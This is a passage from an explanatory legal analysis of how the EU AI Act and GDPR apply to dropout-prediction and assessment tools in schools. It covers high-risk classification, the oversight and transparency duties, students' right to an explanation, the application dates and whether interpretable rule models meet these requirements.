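A tool that evaluates learning outcomes is clearly high-risk if its results count towards a final grade or a qualification, as when a program proposes exam marks. The Commission excludes software that only gives feedback during a course, but a learning assistant that writes a report after each unit becomes high-risk if teachers are meant to use the reports when they decide on grades.

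The Court of Justice could read the entry in Annex III more broadly than the Commission does. The entry includes evaluations whose results "are used to steer the learning process". That seems to cover a program that tests a pupil on fractions and then assigns remedial lessons, even if it gives no grade.

The high-risk list is least likely to cover a tool that only flags dropout risk. None of its entries mentions predictions of failure or dropout, and neither do the Commission's examples for education. Such a tool estimates a future result rather than evaluating what a student has learned. It also resembles the learning analytics platforms that the Commission excludes, which track students' engagement and progress to inform teachers. If a flag only prompts a tutor to phone the student, the tool is probably not high-risk.

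The answer changes if the school uses the flag to restrict what a student can study. Suppose the school in the 200-student course barred the 40 flagged students from next year's advanced class. The classifier would then help to determine their level of education, which is a listed use, even though its rule had not changed.

The provider's stated purpose normally determines whether a system is high-risk. But under Article 25, a school that changes a tool's purpose so that the tool becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A school might do this without realising, for example by regularly using dropout flags in its placement meetings.

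### The exception, and why profiling rules it out

Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if it does not materially influence decisions. The system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already completed, detect patterns in past decisions, or prepare for an assessment. A program that only averages a student's marks can qualify. The European Commission reads these conditions narrowly, so a system that scores or ranks cases is unlikely to count as procedural, and one that makes a specific recommendation about a case does more than prepare for an assessment.

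The exception also does not apply to any system that profiles people, which means using personal data automatically to evaluate or predict things like their performance or behaviour. A classifier that predicts whether a particular student will fail profiles that student, so its provider cannot claim the exception if Annex III lists its use.

Profiling only removes the exception for systems whose use is already listed, so it does not make a system high-risk by itself. If the education entries do not cover a dropout flag, they still do not cover it when it uses a lot of personal data.

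The AI Act does not exempt readable models, but whether it applies can depend on where a model's rules came from. Its introduction excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons" from the definition of AI. If a European school adopted Chicago's on-track rule, which researchers wrote themselves, the Act would probably not apply. It probably would apply to a rule that RIPPER had learned from student records, even if the two rules had identical conditions.

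### What Articles 13, 14 and 26 require

Article 13 requires the provider to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system must come with clear and correct instructions. Wisconsin's explanation of its dropout scores was clear but incorrect, so it would not have met this requirement. The instructions must also cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may cause harm and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups.

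Article 14 is about the people who oversee the system. The provider must supply it in a way that enables them to:

- understand its capacities and limits, and notice when it is not working properly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it

Article 14 requires a system to enable people to oversee it, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate", but does not set a share of wrong predictions that they have to catch. A system could give teachers a button to reject any prediction and explain automation bias on the first screen, and teachers might still accept most of its wrong predictions, as participants in several decision experiments did.

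Article 26 requires the school, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The overseer need not be the class teacher. But if the school chooses the teacher, it can't require them to get the head's permission before ignoring a prediction, because they would then lack the authority to override it. The school must also tell students when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them.

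Under the same article, the school has to keep any of the system's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months. A school that keeps them only that long can't use them to compare predictions with graduation four years later. The logs may also leave out which predictions teachers rejected and why, so a school that wants to learn from those rejections would need to keep its own record, within the limits of data-protection law.

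### The student's right to an explanation

Under Article 86, a student has the right to ask a school to explain a decision it based on the output of a high-risk system, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the student considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The school must clearly explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

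The right to an explanation covers decisions that a person makes with the system's help, so a school cannot refuse to explain a decision because a teacher had the final word. The school has to explain the decision, and explaining the prediction is only part of that. Suppose a school moves a student to a lower maths class. "Your midterm mark was below 50 and you had 8 or more absences" explains the classifier's output, but the student also needs to know whether the school considered anything else and how much weight it gave the prediction.

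If a dropout flag is not high-risk, Article 86 does not apply to it at all.

### When the duties apply

The duties in Articles 13, 14 and 26 were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The position in December 2026 is:

| Provision | When it applies |
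|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Since May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 4 (staff's knowledge of AI) | Since February 2025, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 (explanation) | Since August 2026, but see below |
| AI Act, Articles 13, 14 and 26, for new systems listed in Annex III | From 2 December 2027 |
| The same articles, for older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |
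| The same articles, for other older systems | Only after a significant change in design |

An older system is one that its provider put on the market or into service before the December 2027 date. The provider can keep selling the same model after that date without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A private college could therefore buy a placement tool in 2029 that does not comply with Article 14. It is less clear whether this still holds when a provider retrains a predictor each year on new students, since retraining changes the rules or weights but perhaps not the design. People may also dispute whether a particular state school or university counts as a public authority.

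Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the Omnibus did not postpone it. But it covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which defines which systems are high-risk, does not apply to Annex III systems until December 2027. A student who asked for an explanation today could argue that Annex III already lists the use, while the school could reply that no system is legally high-risk yet. The school's argument seems stronger, but the wording does not settle the question.

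Article 4 already applies to all AI systems, including dropout flags that are not high-risk. It used to require providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. Since the Omnibus, they must "take measures to support" this knowledge, considering their staff's training and the people affected, but they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A school that trained its teachers to use a dashboard would probably comply even if some of them still misread it.

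### What data-protection law adds

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to student records. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Automatically excluding a student from a course would probably be significant enough, but automatically sending an email that offers extra tutoring probably would not. The right has exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent, but even then they can normally ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

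Calculating a score can count as an automated decision even if another organisation acts on it. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes a 2023 judgment about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. The Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract with someone. By analogy, a company's risk score for students might be an automated decision if a university almost always followed it. Over-reliance would then be a legal problem as well as a practical one, because a teacher who approves every prediction adds little human judgement.

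Where Article 22 applies, Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this means in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (case C-203/22, February 2025). A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet did not properly explain the assessment to her.

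The Court held that the customer could require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and it must let her understand which of her data the company used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell a person how far different data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

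A company also cannot refuse to give an explanation simply by calling its method a trade secret. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that the company must submit the information to an authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests. A school that buys a predictor may owe a student an explanation that only the vendor can provide, so it would be wise to cover this in the contract.

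### Whether a rule set would be enough

None of these provisions prescribes a form of model. They require that people be able to do certain things, so a black box with good instructions and explanations could comply, and a white-box model could fail. Suppose a school gives a teacher the two-condition rule from the 200-student course, and the rule is the model that makes the predictions:

| Duty | What the rule provides | What is still missing |
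|---|---|---|
| Interpret the output (Articles 13 and 14) | The conditions behind each warning | How often the warnings are wrong, and for whom |
| Understand the system's limits (Article 14) | Which features it uses | How many failing students it misses, and where it was tested |
| Remain aware of automation bias (Article 14) | Nothing | Training, ideally with examples of wrong predictions |
| Override the output (Articles 14 and 26) | A reason to compare with what the teacher knows | Permission to disagree, and enough time |
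| Explain a decision to the student (Article 86) | The reason for the prediction | How the school used the prediction |
| Explain an automated decision (GDPR, Article 15) | The data used, and what would have changed the result | The consequences for the student, in plain language |

The rule meets the last duty better than it meets the others. A student with a midterm mark of 45 and 8 absences can see both facts in the rule and work out that one fewer absence would have changed the prediction to "will pass". The full diagram of a tree with 362 leaves would probably not be concise enough to give the student, but the student's own path through it might be.

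Giving a surrogate's rule as the reason for a prediction is riskier. Where the surrogate contradicts the black box, as the one described earlier did for 14 of the 50 flagged students, its rule cannot be "the procedure and principles actually applied". Even where the two agree, the black box may have reached its prediction in a different way, so the school's explanation could be clear but wrong.

The rule does worst at countering automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and may even increase it because its features are familiar. It also doesn't give the teacher any authority, which has to come from the school.

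Providers will have more guidance once the technical standards are ready, because the law presumes that a system built to an official standard meets the matching requirements. By October 2026, only one standard had appeared, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated briefing. Until there is a standard for human oversight, providers must decide for themselves what evidence would show that a teacher can interpret and override a prediction. They could run a decision experiment with teachers, but Articles 13, 14 and 26 do not specifically require one.
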